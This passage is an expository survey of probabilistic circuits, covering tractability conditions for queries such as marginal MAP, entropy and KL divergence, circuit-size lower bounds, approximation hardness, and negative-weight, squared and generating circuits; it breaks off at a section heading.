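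Marginal determinism makes marginal MAP easy for a circuit. It means that once the query variables are fixed, each sum node whose scope includes a query variable has at most one non-zero child, whatever values the other variables take. The pass then takes maxima at those nodes and ordinary sums elsewhere. The compiled garden circuit has this property for rain, because its root separates rain from no rain, but not for the sprinkler, which can be on in both branches. When the grass is wet, the mixed pass for the sprinkler gives 0.16 for "on" instead of the correct 0.21.

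The query variables therefore have to be chosen before the circuit is built. Choi and colleagues show that if a circuit is marginal deterministic for every possible set of query variables and gives every state nonzero probability, all its variables must be independent of each other.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. In *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, Wang, Mauá and colleagues (2024) study circuits in which other operations, such as maxima, can replace addition. This lets them treat marginal MAP as a sum, then a switch to a different arithmetic, then a maximum. They found that an earlier published condition for a family of queries including marginal MAP was not sufficient. Their counterexample is the formula "$X$ and $Y$, or $X$ and not $Y$". It is deterministic as written, but after summing out $Y$, both halves are non-zero when $X$ is true. The correct answer to their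 query is 2, but the earlier algorithm gives 1. Adding marginal determinism makes the condition sufficient.

### Products, entropy and divergence

Some queries involve two circuits, or a function of a circuit's output. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) breaks such queries into a few basic operations, including products, powers, quotients and logarithms, followed by a sum over all states. For each operation, it proves which properties of the input keep the output smooth and decomposable. One can then check that a new query is tractable by following these properties through its steps.

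The product of two circuits $p$ and $q$ is easy if they are compatible, meaning that wherever product nodes in the two circuits cover the same variables, they split them in the same way. Suppose both circuits separate rain from the other two garden variables. Then

$$p_1(r)\,p_2(s,w) \times q_1(r)\,q_2(s,w) = \big[p_1(r)\,q_1(r)\big]\big[p_2(s,w)\,q_2(s,w)\big]$$

and the right-hand side is again a decomposable product of two smaller problems. If $q$ instead grouped rain with the sprinkler, no such regrouping would work. At sum nodes, every child of one circuit meets every child of the other, so the result can have up to $|p||q|$ edges. Two circuits with 10,000 edges each could produce one with 100 million.

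A circuit compatible with itself is structured-decomposable, meaning that all its products split their variables according to one fixed tree, called a vtree. Two such circuits can still be incompatible if they follow different vtrees, and computing their product as a decomposable circuit is then #P-hard, even if both are deterministic.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

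The obstacle here is the logarithm of a sum, which doesn't generally split into simpler parts. In a deterministic circuit, only one term of each sum is non-zero, so the logarithm applies to that term alone. The entropy of a sum node with normalized weights then follows directly from its children:

$$H(n) = \sum_c \theta_{n,c}\big(H(c) - \log \theta_{n,c}\big)$$

KL divergence, $\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. One could use it to ask how different a city's traffic is on rainy and sunny days. It needs both determinism and compatibility, because it combines a logarithm with a product. These are the conditions for several such queries, on top of smoothness and decomposability:

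| Query | Easy if | Hardness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of $p$ and $q$ | compatible | #P-hard without compatibility |
| Entropy of $p$ | deterministic | coNP-hard without determinism |
| KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ | compatible, both deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
| Squared difference, $\sum_x (p(x)-q(x))^2$ | compatible | #P-hard without compatibility |

(A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.) The last row suggests using squared difference to compare two compatible circuits that aren't deterministic, since we can't expect to compute their KL divergence exactly.

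When the conditions hold, the computations are practical. Vergari and colleagues tested several of these queries on circuits learned from 20 real datasets. Most took under a second, and the slowest, a KL divergence whose intermediate circuit had over 3 million edges, took just over a minute.

### Conditioning on a logical formula

Evidence such as "it rained and the grass is wet" fixes some variables, so it needs only the ordinary marginal pass. "It rained or the sprinkler ran" doesn't fix either variable, so it needs more than that pass.

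One solution is to turn the formula into a second circuit that outputs 1 for states where it is true and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two circuits and summing over all states gives the formula's probability. Dividing the product by that probability gives a new circuit for the distribution conditional on the formula, which can be queried further. The same operation can make a language model's output satisfy a rule.

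The formula's circuit needs to be deterministic. If $r$ stands for rain and $s$ for the sprinkler, writing "rain or sprinkler" as $r + s$ gives 2 when both are true. In the compiled garden, the probability then comes out as $0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45$, which counts the 0.05 chance of both twice. The deterministic version, $r + \bar{r}s$ ("rain, or no rain and the sprinkler"), gives the correct 0.4.

The two circuits also need to be compatible. Vergari and colleagues show that the circuit for the distribution itself doesn't have to be deterministic, and that the method extends to formulas with conditions on single continuous variables, such as a temperature above 20 degrees.

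However, a short formula can require an enormous circuit. Suppose the model is just $n$ independent fair coins. The probability of a formula is then the number of its solutions divided by $2^n$, so computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which is #P-hard in general. Because the model is so simple, the difficulty comes entirely from the formula.

### Checking a plan and choosing one

Suppose a circuit models a sequence of actions $a$, the events $x$ that might follow, and whether the plan succeeds. The probability that a given plan succeeds, $P(\text{success} \mid a)$, is an ordinary conditional probability, so computing it takes two passes. A guardrail that computes how likely a proposed action is to cause harm needs only this kind of query.

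Finding the best plan is much harder. If the model gives all plans the same prior probability, the best one is the solution to

$$\max_a \sum_x P(\text{success}, x, a)$$

which is a marginal MAP query. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion plans. Each is cheap to check, but checking them all is not. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, note that this type of inference is NP-hard even when the model's graph is a tree. A system that used a circuit to choose plans would usually need some search on top of it.

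Replacing the sum over events with a maximum makes the problem easier in some models, but it finds the plan with the most probable single way to succeed, which may not be the plan most likely to succeed. Suppose plan A can succeed in only one way, with probability 0.4, while plan B can succeed in three ways, each with probability 0.2. Plan B is better, at 0.6, but the maximum selects plan A. This is the same mistake as in the weather mixture. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues find that such substitutes are adequate only when events are fairly predictable.

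A planner can also react to events instead of fixing every action in advance. It works backwards from the last step, alternating between finding the best action in each possible state and averaging over what might happen next. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that this is a different type of inference from marginal MAP. Planning this way is tractable when the states are few enough to list, but a world described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

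Even checking a plan takes more care if the model comes from records of what people chose to do. Gardeners tend to run sprinklers in dry weather, so such records may link sprinklers with brown lawns. To estimate the effect of turning one on, a standard correction averages over the weather, $z$:

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(y \mid a, z)$$

Wang and colleagues give conditions under which a circuit can compute this exactly, including determinism with respect to $a$ and $z$ together. Smoothness and decomposability alone are not enough.

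### What "exact" leaves out

Peharz sums up one limit of exact inference as "garbage in, garbage out". An exact answer can still be wrong about the world if the model is wrong, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

Some conditionals also have no answer because the evidence has probability zero. In the garden table, wet grass is impossible without rain or the sprinkler. If a neighbour waters the lawn with a hose, the gardener may observe wet grass with no rain and the sprinkler off, and any conditional given this observation is $0/0$. Peharz notes that for discrete variables, one may then assign an arbitrary conditional distribution without contradicting the model. The model therefore provides no guidance here, or for a plan that has probability zero under the model, perhaps because nobody in the training data ever tried it.

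Continuous measurements are a partial exception. A temperature of exactly 20 degrees has probability zero, but conditioning on it still works if the density there is continuous and above zero.

Modellers can avoid dividing by zero by giving every state a small probability. But when the evidence would otherwise have had zero probability, the answer depends entirely on how they distributed those small probabilities.

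## Proofs that some distributions need very large circuits

A pass takes time proportional to the number of edges in the circuit, so exact inference is fast only if the circuit is small. Any distribution over yes-or-no variables can be written as a circuit that mixes one product of leaves per state at the root, but that circuit is no smaller than the full table. Many distributions also have a far smaller circuit. However, several proofs show that some simply defined distributions have no such circuit if the weights must be non-negative, as they are in every circuit described so far.

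### Compiling a Bayesian network

If a modeller already has a Bayesian network, standard compilation methods come with a guarantee on the size of the circuit. It depends on the network's treewidth, which measures how tangled the graph is. To compute the treewidth:

1. Link each variable to the variables it directly depends on, and link those variables to each other.
2. Remove the variables one at a time. Before removing a variable, link all of its remaining neighbours to each other.
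3. Note the largest number of neighbours that any variable had at the moment of its removal.

The treewidth is the smallest number that any removal order can give. Removing a variable corresponds to summing it out, and the circuit needs separate nodes for every combination of its neighbours' values. Compiling a model with $n$ binary variables and treewidth $w$ gives a circuit with on the order of $n \cdot 2^{w+1}$ edges.

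Suppose a garden has 900 plots, each wet or dry. If the plots lie in a line and each depends only on the one before it, the treewidth is 1 and the formula gives 3,600. If they form a 30-by-30 grid and each depends on the plot above it and the plot to its left, the treewidth is 30 and the formula gives about 1.9 trillion.

This is only an upper limit, and some networks with high treewidth have small circuits. Suppose the 900 plots are independent and an alarm sounds if any of them is dry. The alarm depends directly on every plot, so the treewidth is 900. But a circuit can process the plots in order, with one node for "all wet so far" and another for "at least one dry", which takes only a few edges per plot. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* that a circuit can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent graphical model. A proof that a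 distribution needs a large circuit therefore has to rule out every small one.

### The spanning-tree distribution

We shouldn't expect a distribution to have a small circuit if its marginals are #P-hard to compute. But Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, point out that such distributions are unlikely to be learnable with any model, so it's debatable whether this counts against circuits. They ask instead whether a distribution can have marginals that are easy to compute and still have no small circuit. According to them, Poon and Domingos had speculated that no such distributions exist.

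Their counterexample is a distribution over road networks connecting some or all of $m$ towns. Each pair of towns has a yes-or-no variable that records whether a road joins them, so there are $n = m(m-1)/2$ variables. A spanning tree is a network that connects all the towns and contains no loops. The distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other network probability zero. With four towns, 16 of the 64 possible networks are spanning trees.

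The marginals are easy because a determinant counts spanning trees. Make a matrix with the number of roads available to each town on the diagonal, and −1 wherever a road is available between two towns. Then delete the row and column of any one town and take the determinant. For towns A, B, C and D, deleting D gives

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1\\-1&3&-1\\-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix} = 16 \qquad\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\0&2&-1\\-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix} = 8$$

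The left-hand matrix includes every road, and the right-hand one leaves out the road between A and B, so the probability that this road is absent is 8/16 = 1/2. To require a road instead, we merge the two towns it connects. Martens and Medabalimi show that computing any marginal takes about $n^{1.19}$ steps.

They also prove that, for more than 20 towns, every smooth and decomposable circuit for this distribution has more than $2^{m/30240}$ nodes. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

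Three towns joined in a triangle by roads $a$, $b$ and $c$ are enough to show the main idea. The spanning trees are the three networks with exactly two roads. Suppose a single product $g(a,b) \times h(c)$ represented all three. To cover the tree with $a$ and $b$, $g$ must be non-zero when both are present. To cover the other two trees, $h$ must be non-zero when $c$ is present. But then the product is also non-zero when all three roads are present, which is a loop. Adding more products can't fix this, because without negative weights they can't cancel the loop's probability. So each product has to leave out at least one tree, and we need at least two products.

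The general proof has the same structure:

1. A circuit of size $s$ equals a sum of at most $s^2$ products $g \times h$, where $g$ and $h$ depend on separate groups of roads and each group contains at least a third of them. To find the first product, rewrite the circuit so that every node has at most two children. Then walk down from the root, always moving to the child with the larger scope. The scope can't shrink by more than half in one step, so the walk must reach a node that covers between one third and two thirds of the variables. That node gives $g$, and whatever the circuit multiplies it by gives $h$. Remove the node and repeat.
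2. For one of these products, colour $g$'s roads red and $h$'s roads blue. Any three towns with roads of both colours between them restrict the product, as in the small example. If two of the roads are red and one is blue, the product must be zero either whenever both red roads are present or whenever the blue one is.
3. With at least 20 towns, at least $m^3/60$ sets of three towns have roads of both colours, so the product must obey at least that many restrictions.
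4. Very few spanning trees obey them all. Martens and Medabalimi generate a random tree from a random walk between towns and show that the walk almost always breaks a restriction. Each product is therefore non-zero on at most a fraction $2^{-m/15120}$ of the trees.
5. Covering every tree takes at least $2^{m/15120}$ products. The circuit supplies at most $s^2$, so $s$ must be at least $2^{m/30240}$.

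The result shows how circuit size grows, but the lower bound it gives is tiny for any realistic case. With 1,000 towns and about half a million variables, the bound guarantees only 1.02 nodes. A circuit already needs at least one leaf per variable, and the bound doesn't exceed that number until there are about 1.2 million towns. Martens and Medabalimi expected that a tighter analysis could lower the constant 30,240 substantially.

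Some deep models can represent this distribution compactly. Checking whether a graph is a spanning tree takes a number of logic gates roughly proportional to $n$, and a neural network can imitate those gates. Martens and Medabalimi also argue that these models can represent anything a circuit can, with only a polynomial increase in size. The deep models are strictly more expressive for their size, but they don't provide exact marginals.

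The determinant avoids the bound by using subtraction, which suggests allowing negative weights. Even that wouldn't give every distribution with easy marginals a small circuit. Broadrick and colleagues construct a set of constraints, each of which fixes whether the number of ones among certain variables is odd or even. Counting the solutions is easy because each independent constraint halves their number, but counting only those with a given total number of ones is #P-hard. The known circuit models, including those with subtraction, can do this restricted count efficiently, so a small circuit for these constraints would solve a #P-hard problem. Unlike the spanning-tree bound, this argument assumes that #P-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. Computational Complexity reports a 2026 proof by Anthropic that needs no such assumption and shows that the permanent, which is the determinant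 without its minus signs, has no polynomial-size circuit even with subtraction.

### The cost of each structural property

A distribution may have a small circuit of one type and only huge circuits of another. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) compares the sizes of different types of circuits with non-negative weights over binary variables. It defines one type as at least as succinct as another if every circuit of the second type has an equivalent of the first type that is at most polynomially larger.

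Their method turns each arithmetic circuit into a logical one. Sums become ORs, products become ANDs, and every non-zero constant becomes 1. The logical circuit has the same size and is true for exactly the states with non-zero probability. It is also smooth, decomposable or deterministic whenever the original was. Size gaps that researchers had proved between classes of logical circuits therefore carry over to probabilistic ones.

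The map also covers consistency, Poon and Domingos's weaker alternative to decomposability. These are the main results:

| Property added | Starting class | Worst-case growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness | decomposable | polynomial |
| Decomposability | smooth and consistent | polynomial |
| Smoothness | consistent | exponential |
| Determinism | decomposable | exponential |
| Determinism | consistent | exponential |

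None of these results depends on an unproved assumption. A consistent circuit can be exponentially smaller than any decomposable equivalent, but only if it isn't smooth. A single pass then no longer guarantees correct marginals, so the smaller size doesn't help with exact inference. The larger circuits that determinism can require matter more in practice, because exact MAP and entropy computations rely on determinism.

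A function devised by Martin Sauerhoff shows that requiring determinism can make a circuit much larger. Take an $n \times n$ grid of plots, and count the rows in which the number of wet plots is divisible by 3. Sauerhoff's function is true if that count is odd, or if the same count for columns is odd. A small circuit can compute the row condition one row at a time, since it needs separate nodes only for the current row's total modulo 3 and for whether the count so far is odd or even. Another small circuit can do the same for the columns. Combining the two with a sum node gives a decomposable circuit with about $n^2$ nodes, but the sum node is not deterministic because many grids satisfy both conditions. Every deterministic and decomposable circuit for the function has size at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$, which grows exponentially with $n$. This bound holds even if negative weights are allowed,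 because each state gets at most one non-zero contribution in a deterministic circuit, so no contributions can cancel.

Requiring all the products to follow one vtree (structured decomposability) can also make circuits exponentially less expressive for their size. *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) credits this result to Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche. de Colnet and Mengel prove an exponential lower bound on the size of structured-decomposable circuits that holds even with negative weights. Their example has a variable for each vertex of a well-connected graph, and each edge contributes a factor of 2 if the variable at either end is 1.

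### Trees and shared nodes

Many algorithms that learn a circuit's structure from data produce a tree, in which each node feeds into only one parent. A tree can't reuse an intermediate result, so it needs a copy for each use.

The hidden Markov model with 100 states and 50 steps shows how much larger a circuit could become when converted to a tree. Its circuit has about half a million edges because all the states at one step share the results from the previous step. Copying every shared node would bring back the $10^{100}$ separate paths. A better tree splits the sequence in the middle. For each possible state at the midpoint, it multiplies a tree for the first half by a tree for the second half, and then splits each half in the same way. This takes roughly $(2 \times 100)^{\log_2 50}$, or about $10^{13}$, nodes, which is far fewer than $10^{100}$ but still impractical.

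Yin and Zhao (2024) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* that any circuit over $n$ variables whose size is polynomial in $n$ has an equivalent tree-structured circuit of size $n^{O(\log n)}$. For 1,000 variables, ignoring constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

Their construction first rebuilds the circuit with depth proportional to $\log n$, keeping its size polynomial, and then copies the shared nodes. The first step also means that a small circuit never has to be very deep, although the shallow version may be considerably larger. Martens and Medabalimi had also found that each extra layer lets polynomial-size circuits represent more functions, but that the benefit largely disappears once the depth reaches about $(\log n)^2$.

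It is less clear how large a tree has to be. In *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, Yin and Zhao describe a distribution that has a general circuit of size $O(n \log n)$ but no polynomial-size tree whose depth grows more slowly than $\log n$. They leave open whether the depth restriction is necessary and whether $n^{O(\log n)}$ is the best possible size. Martens and Medabalimi had reported functions that are easy for general circuits and hard for trees of any depth, but Yin and Zhao consider it unclear whether the polynomial behind that result has a small general circuit.

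### Settling for an approximation

All these results concern exact representation, except the spanning-tree bound, which also rules out small circuits that come arbitrarily close to the target. A model learned from data only has to be close enough. In *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Leland and Choi (2025) asked whether allowing a fixed amount of error makes small circuits possible.

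They measure error with $f$-divergences, a family of measures that compare a target distribution $P$ with an approximation $Q$:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t) = |t-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The total variation distance between the eight-state garden table and the two-component garden circuit from earlier sections is about 0.46.

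Leland and Choi prove that, given a description of a distribution, it is NP-hard to construct a model that has tractable marginals and is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. For KL divergence, the threshold is 1/8. The result covers every type of model with tractable marginals, including circuits with negative weights.

The proof is short. Take any logical formula $F$ over variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, add a variable $Y$, and form

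$$F' = (Y \text{ and } F) \text{ or } (\text{not } Y \text{ and } X_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } X_n)$$

Let $P$ be the uniform distribution over the solutions of $F'$. If $F$ has no solutions, the only solution of $F'$ has $Y$ false, so $P(Y) = 0$. If $F$ has $c$ solutions, then $P(Y) = c/(c+1)$, which is at least 1/2. A model within 1/4 of $P$ must give $Y$ a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. One marginal query would therefore show whether $F$ has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

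This makes a good approximation hard to *find*, but it doesn't show that no small one exists. The proof therefore doesn't establish Leland and Choi's conclusion that polynomial-size tractable models can't approximate every distribution unless P = NP. Suppose $F$ has exactly one solution. Then $P$ has only two possible states, each with probability 1/2, and a circuit with two product nodes represents it exactly. The only difficulty is finding the solution, and a learner given samples from $P$ would see it within a few draws. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to compiling arbitrary models into circuits, even approximately, but it implies much less about learning circuits from data.

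Their other main result is a lower bound on size. They turn the small circuit for Sauerhoff's function into a probability distribution that has a decomposable circuit of size $O(n^2)$. If the circuit must also be deterministic, it has size at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$, even if it only approximates the distribution to within a total variation distance of just under 1/16. To prove this, they remove the least probable states from the deterministic circuit. The remaining states nearly match those where Sauerhoff's function is true, and by an existing theorem, even a near match requires exponential size. Like the exact result, this one needs no unproved assumption.

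For circuits that don't have to be deterministic, neither Leland and Choi nor Martens and Medabalimi give a specific distribution that provably needs an exponentially large circuit at a fixed level of error.

Even a close approximation can give bad answers to some queries. If the total variation distance is below $\varepsilon$, every marginal is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The error in a conditional can be much larger, because dividing by the probability of rare evidence magnifies it. Suppose a warning sign appears with probability 0.001 and the probability of harm given the sign is 30%, so the joint probability of the sign and harm is 0.0003. A model that puts this joint probability at 0.000001, and moves the difference to "sign but no harm", is less than 0.0003 away from the truth in total variation distance. Yet it gives a 0.1% chance of harm when the sign appears. A circuit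 would compute that 0.1% exactly, so the error would come entirely from the model and not from inference.

### Constructed examples and natural data

These lower bounds are worst-case results about distributions that mathematicians chose because they are hard for circuits. The examples depend on strict rules that involve many variables at once. One extra road can turn a spanning tree into a network with a loop, and one extra wet plot can change the value of Sauerhoff's function. Some real data also obey strict global rules. For example, a computer program has to compile, and every step of a valid proof has to follow from what came before. But a strict rule doesn't necessarily require a large circuit, as the alarm with 900 plots shows.

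No theorem shows that small circuits can represent natural data. Low treewidth would guarantee a small circuit, but few real-world problems have it. Martens and Medabalimi left open whether most natural distributions are "of a fundamentally different character" from their spanning-tree example. They also asked whether other deep models could learn that distribution in practice. A neural network of modest size can represent it, but training might not find the right weights.

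## Negative weights and other ways to widen the class

The lower bound for spanning trees depends on the circuit being unable to subtract. If one product gives probability to a network with a loop, no other product can cancel it. Negative weights make such cancellation possible. One pass over a smooth and decomposable circuit still gives correct sums, because the proof only reorders additions and does not depend on the signs of the weights. But some outputs could be negative, so they are no longer guaranteed to be probabilities.

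### A ring from two bumps

Suppose a density on the plane is high along a ring and zero at the centre. An ordinary mixture of round bumps (normal distributions) needs many small ones placed around the ring. Subtraction needs only two, a wide bump minus a narrow one with the same centre. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 give

$$p = \frac{1}{6\pi}\left(e^{-r^2/8} - e^{-r^2/2}\right)$$

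where $r$ is the distance from the centre. The two terms cancel at the centre, and the density peaks about 1.9 units away from it.

Changing the weights to 1.5 and −0.5 keeps both their sum and the total probability at 1, but the density at the centre becomes about −0.02. For these two bumps, the subtracted weight can be at most 1/3 if the density is to stay non-negative everywhere. Loconte, Sladek and colleagues (2024) note in *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring* that researchers have derived such rules for a few simple families, but that other families may have no convenient formula.

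*Learning Negative Mixture Models by Tensor Decompositions* (2014) points out that any mixture with negative weights is one ordinary mixture minus another. The result is valid if the first mixture is at least as large as the second in every state. A circuit with hundreds of variables has far too many states to check one at a time. Agarwal and Bläser (2024) prove in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits—Demystified* that deciding whether a circuit with negative weights represents a probability distribution is hard in general.

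### Squaring the circuit

Loconte, Sladek and colleagues get around the problem by squaring. They let a circuit $c$ output any real number, and define the probability of a state as $c(x)^2/Z$, where $Z$ is the total of $c(x)^2$ over all states. For a mixture of $K$ components,

$$c(x)^2 = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i c_i(x)\right)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_i w_j\, c_i(x)\, c_j(x)$$

No choice of weights can make this negative. Squaring the difference of two bumps gives a slightly different ring:

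$$\left(e^{-r^2/8} - e^{-r^2/2}\right)^2 = e^{-r^2/4} - 2e^{-5r^2/8} + e^{-r^2}$$

Each term on the right is a multiple of a normal density, so it is easy to integrate, and $Z = 1.8\pi$. Doubling the weight of the narrow bump would still give a valid distribution, but the centre of the ring would no longer be empty, because $c$ would be −1 there and squaring would turn that dip into a peak.

Computing marginals requires a new circuit that represents $c^2$, because summing out variables in $c$ and then squaring can give the wrong result. For example, if $c$ is 1 for rain and −1 for no rain, the squares add up to 2, but adding first and then squaring gives 0. We build the new circuit by multiplying $c$ by itself node by node, which produces cross terms at sum nodes, where two different children are multiplied together. As with any two circuits multiplied this way, the factors must be compatible,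 so $c$ has to be compatible with itself, which means it is structured-decomposable. If $c$ is only decomposable, building a decomposable circuit for $c^2$ is #P-hard.

Once the squared circuit exists, the usual pass gives exact marginals, but the number of steps grows quadratically with the size of each layer. Loconte and colleagues show that if $c$ has $L$ layers and evaluating the largest takes $M$ steps, a marginal takes on the order of $L \cdot M^2$ steps. A squared version of the earlier hidden Markov model, which has half a million edges, could need about 5 billion steps per marginal if it has the same layers.

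Computing the probability of a complete state takes less work, because it only requires evaluating $c$ and squaring the output. Training on complete data mostly needs such evaluations, plus one calculation of $Z$ per batch. But a world model has to answer queries about partly observed states, and each such query requires the quadratic computation. In graphics, *3D Student Splatting and Scooping* (2025) uses negative components to remove colour from a scene. It tried squaring but dropped it because the interactions between every pair of components made the model much slower.

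Negative weights also rule out the hidden-variable interpretation of sum nodes, because a weight of −1/3 can't be the probability of a hidden choice. The standard methods for training and for learning a circuit's structure depend on that interpretation, so they fail too. Sampling remains tractable because marginals do. Negative weights add nothing to deterministic circuits, so they don't help a modeller who needs determinism for exact MAP queries. At most one child of a sum node in such a circuit is non-zero, so all the cross terms vanish when the circuit is squared. Loconte and colleagues prove that the result is a non-negative circuit with the same structure.

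### What squares can and can't represent

In other circuits, the savings can be exponential. Take $d$ garden plots, some of which are neighbours, and let $m$ be the number of neighbouring pairs in which both plots are wet. Give each state a probability proportional to $(1-m)^2$. A squared circuit of size $O(d^2)$ represents this distribution, but for some arrangements of neighbours, every non-negative structured-decomposable circuit that represents it has size at least $2^{\Omega(d)}$. Loconte and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds for non-negative circuits that are only decomposable.

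The reverse can also happen. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari (2024), in *Sum of Squares Circuits*, use $k$ switches $X_i$, each with a row of $k$ binary digits $X_{i,j}$:

$$\text{SUM}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} X_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} 2^{j-1} X_{i,j}$$

The function adds up the binary numbers in the rows whose switches are on. A non-negative circuit can compute it with a number of edges proportional to the number of variables, $d = k(k+1)$. For a squared circuit, the circuit before squaring must output a square root of the total, positive or negative, for every state. The square root of a sum is generally not the sum of the square roots, and this circuit needs size at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{d})}$. The bound applies to squares built by the standard multiplication algorithm. Loconte and colleagues think another method is unlikely to produce a small circuit for the same function, but they haven't ruled it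 out.

So neither class contains the other, but adding several squares together gives a class that can beat both. Since $X^2 = X$ when $X$ is 0 or 1, SUM is already a sum of $k^2$ simple squares:

$$\text{SUM}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(2^{(j-1)/2} X_i X_{i,j}\right)^2$$

The circuits being squared must all be compatible with each other. Loconte and colleagues combine SUM with the wet-plot function, using two extra variables to turn each function on or off. A sum-of-squares circuit of size $O(d^3)$ can represent the result, but a non-negative structured-decomposable circuit or a single squared circuit needs size $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{d})}$.

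This also explains why complex numbers help. If a circuit outputs $a + ib$, its squared magnitude is $a^2 + b^2$, a sum of two real squares. Tests on four tabular datasets agree with the theory. With roughly equal numbers of parameters, a single complex square consistently fitted held-out data better than a non-negative circuit, while a single real square did worse on three of the four datasets. The earlier paper had found that real squares did better than non-negative circuits on the same datasets, but it reported the best result for each model rather than the spread over repeated runs. The later paper found that training real squares was often unstable, which may account for the difference.

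Sums of squares have limits of their own. The Motzkin polynomial,

$$1 + x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2$$

is never negative, because the average of the first three terms is always at least their geometric mean, $x^2y^2$. Yet it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Loconte and colleagues extend it to a family over $d$ variables that has structured-decomposable circuits of size $O(d^2)$ with negative weights and polynomial leaves, but no sum-of-squares circuit of any size with such leaves.

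For binary variables, a sum of squares can represent every non-negative function, but the circuit may need to be exponentially large. Loconte and colleagues leave open whether every small non-negative structured-decomposable circuit has a small sum-of-squares equivalent. They do show that, when the variables have finitely many values, every structured-decomposable circuit $c$ with negative weights is the difference of two sum-of-squares circuits of size $O(|c|^3)$. However, such a difference can be negative, so this form brings back the original problem of guaranteeing non-negativity.

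### Determinants and generating polynomials

Determinantal point processes are a much older way to use subtraction. They are distributions over subsets of a collection, defined by a matrix $K$ with a row and column for each item. The probability that all the items in a group are present is the determinant of the part of $K$ that covers them. The random spanning trees of the previous section are an example. With four towns, the matrix for three roads that form a triangle is

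$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/4 & -1/4 \\ -1/4 & 1/2 & -1/4 \\ -1/4 & -1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each road is present with probability 1/2. Two of them are both present with probability $1/4 - 1/16 = 3/16$, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give. The determinant of the whole matrix is 0, so the loop never occurs.

These models compute marginals quickly, and they compactly represent a distribution that small non-negative circuits can't represent. But in the standard version, where $K$ is symmetric, the presence of one item never makes another more likely, so the model can't capture the fact that grass is more likely to be wet when it rains.

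In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed probabilistic generating circuits to cover both determinantal point processes and ordinary circuits. A generating circuit stores probabilities as the coefficients of a polynomial. For rain and wet grass, with the sprinkler summed out of the original table, the polynomial is

$$g(r,w) = 0.64 + 0.015\,r + 0.16\,w + 0.185\,rw$$

The coefficient of $rw$ is the probability of both, and the constant is the probability of neither. Setting $r = 1$ makes the coefficient of $w$ the probability of wet grass, which is $0.16 + 0.185 = 0.345$.

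It seemed that this new representation gave generating circuits their power. Two groups independently showed in 2024 that it comes from negative weights instead. Broadrick, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, convert a generating polynomial into the usual kind, with separate indicators for true and false, by substituting ratios:

$$\bar{r}\,\bar{w}\; g\!\left(\frac{r}{\bar{r}}, \frac{w}{\bar{w}}\right) = 0.64\,\bar{r}\bar{w} + 0.015\,r\bar{w} + 0.16\,\bar{r}w + 0.185\,rw$$

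A theorem by Strassen then removes the divisions, turning a generating circuit of size $s$ over $n$ binary variables into an ordinary circuit of size $O(sn^2)$, usually with negative weights. Setting every "false" indicator to 1 is enough to convert an ordinary circuit into a generating circuit.

The converted circuit need not be decomposable. Its intermediate nodes may contain powers such as $r^2$, provided they cancel before the root. The marginals are still exact, but only because the final polynomial has the right form. A modeller can't confirm that form by inspecting which variables each product combines, but Agarwal and Bläser show that a fast randomized test can check it. Checking that no state has negative probability is harder.

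The equivalence breaks down for variables with more values, which a generating polynomial represents as higher powers. Suppose there are $n$ people and $n$ seats. Each person likes three seats, and each seat appeals to three people. Everyone independently picks one of their three at random. Let $V_j$ count the people who pick seat $j$, so it has four possible values, from 0 to 3. The generating circuit is tiny:

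$$\prod_{\text{people } i}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \text{ liked by } i} V_j$$

The probability that every seat gets exactly one person is the number of ways to give everyone a seat they like, divided by $3^n$. Counting those ways is #P-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute marginals for generating circuits over variables with four or more values unless FP = #P, where FP is the class of functions computable in polynomial time. For three values, Agarwal and Bläser proved hardness only for queries that sum over some of a variable's values. Ordinary circuits with negative weights avoid the problem by using a separate indicator for each value.

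### Letting a neural network set the weights

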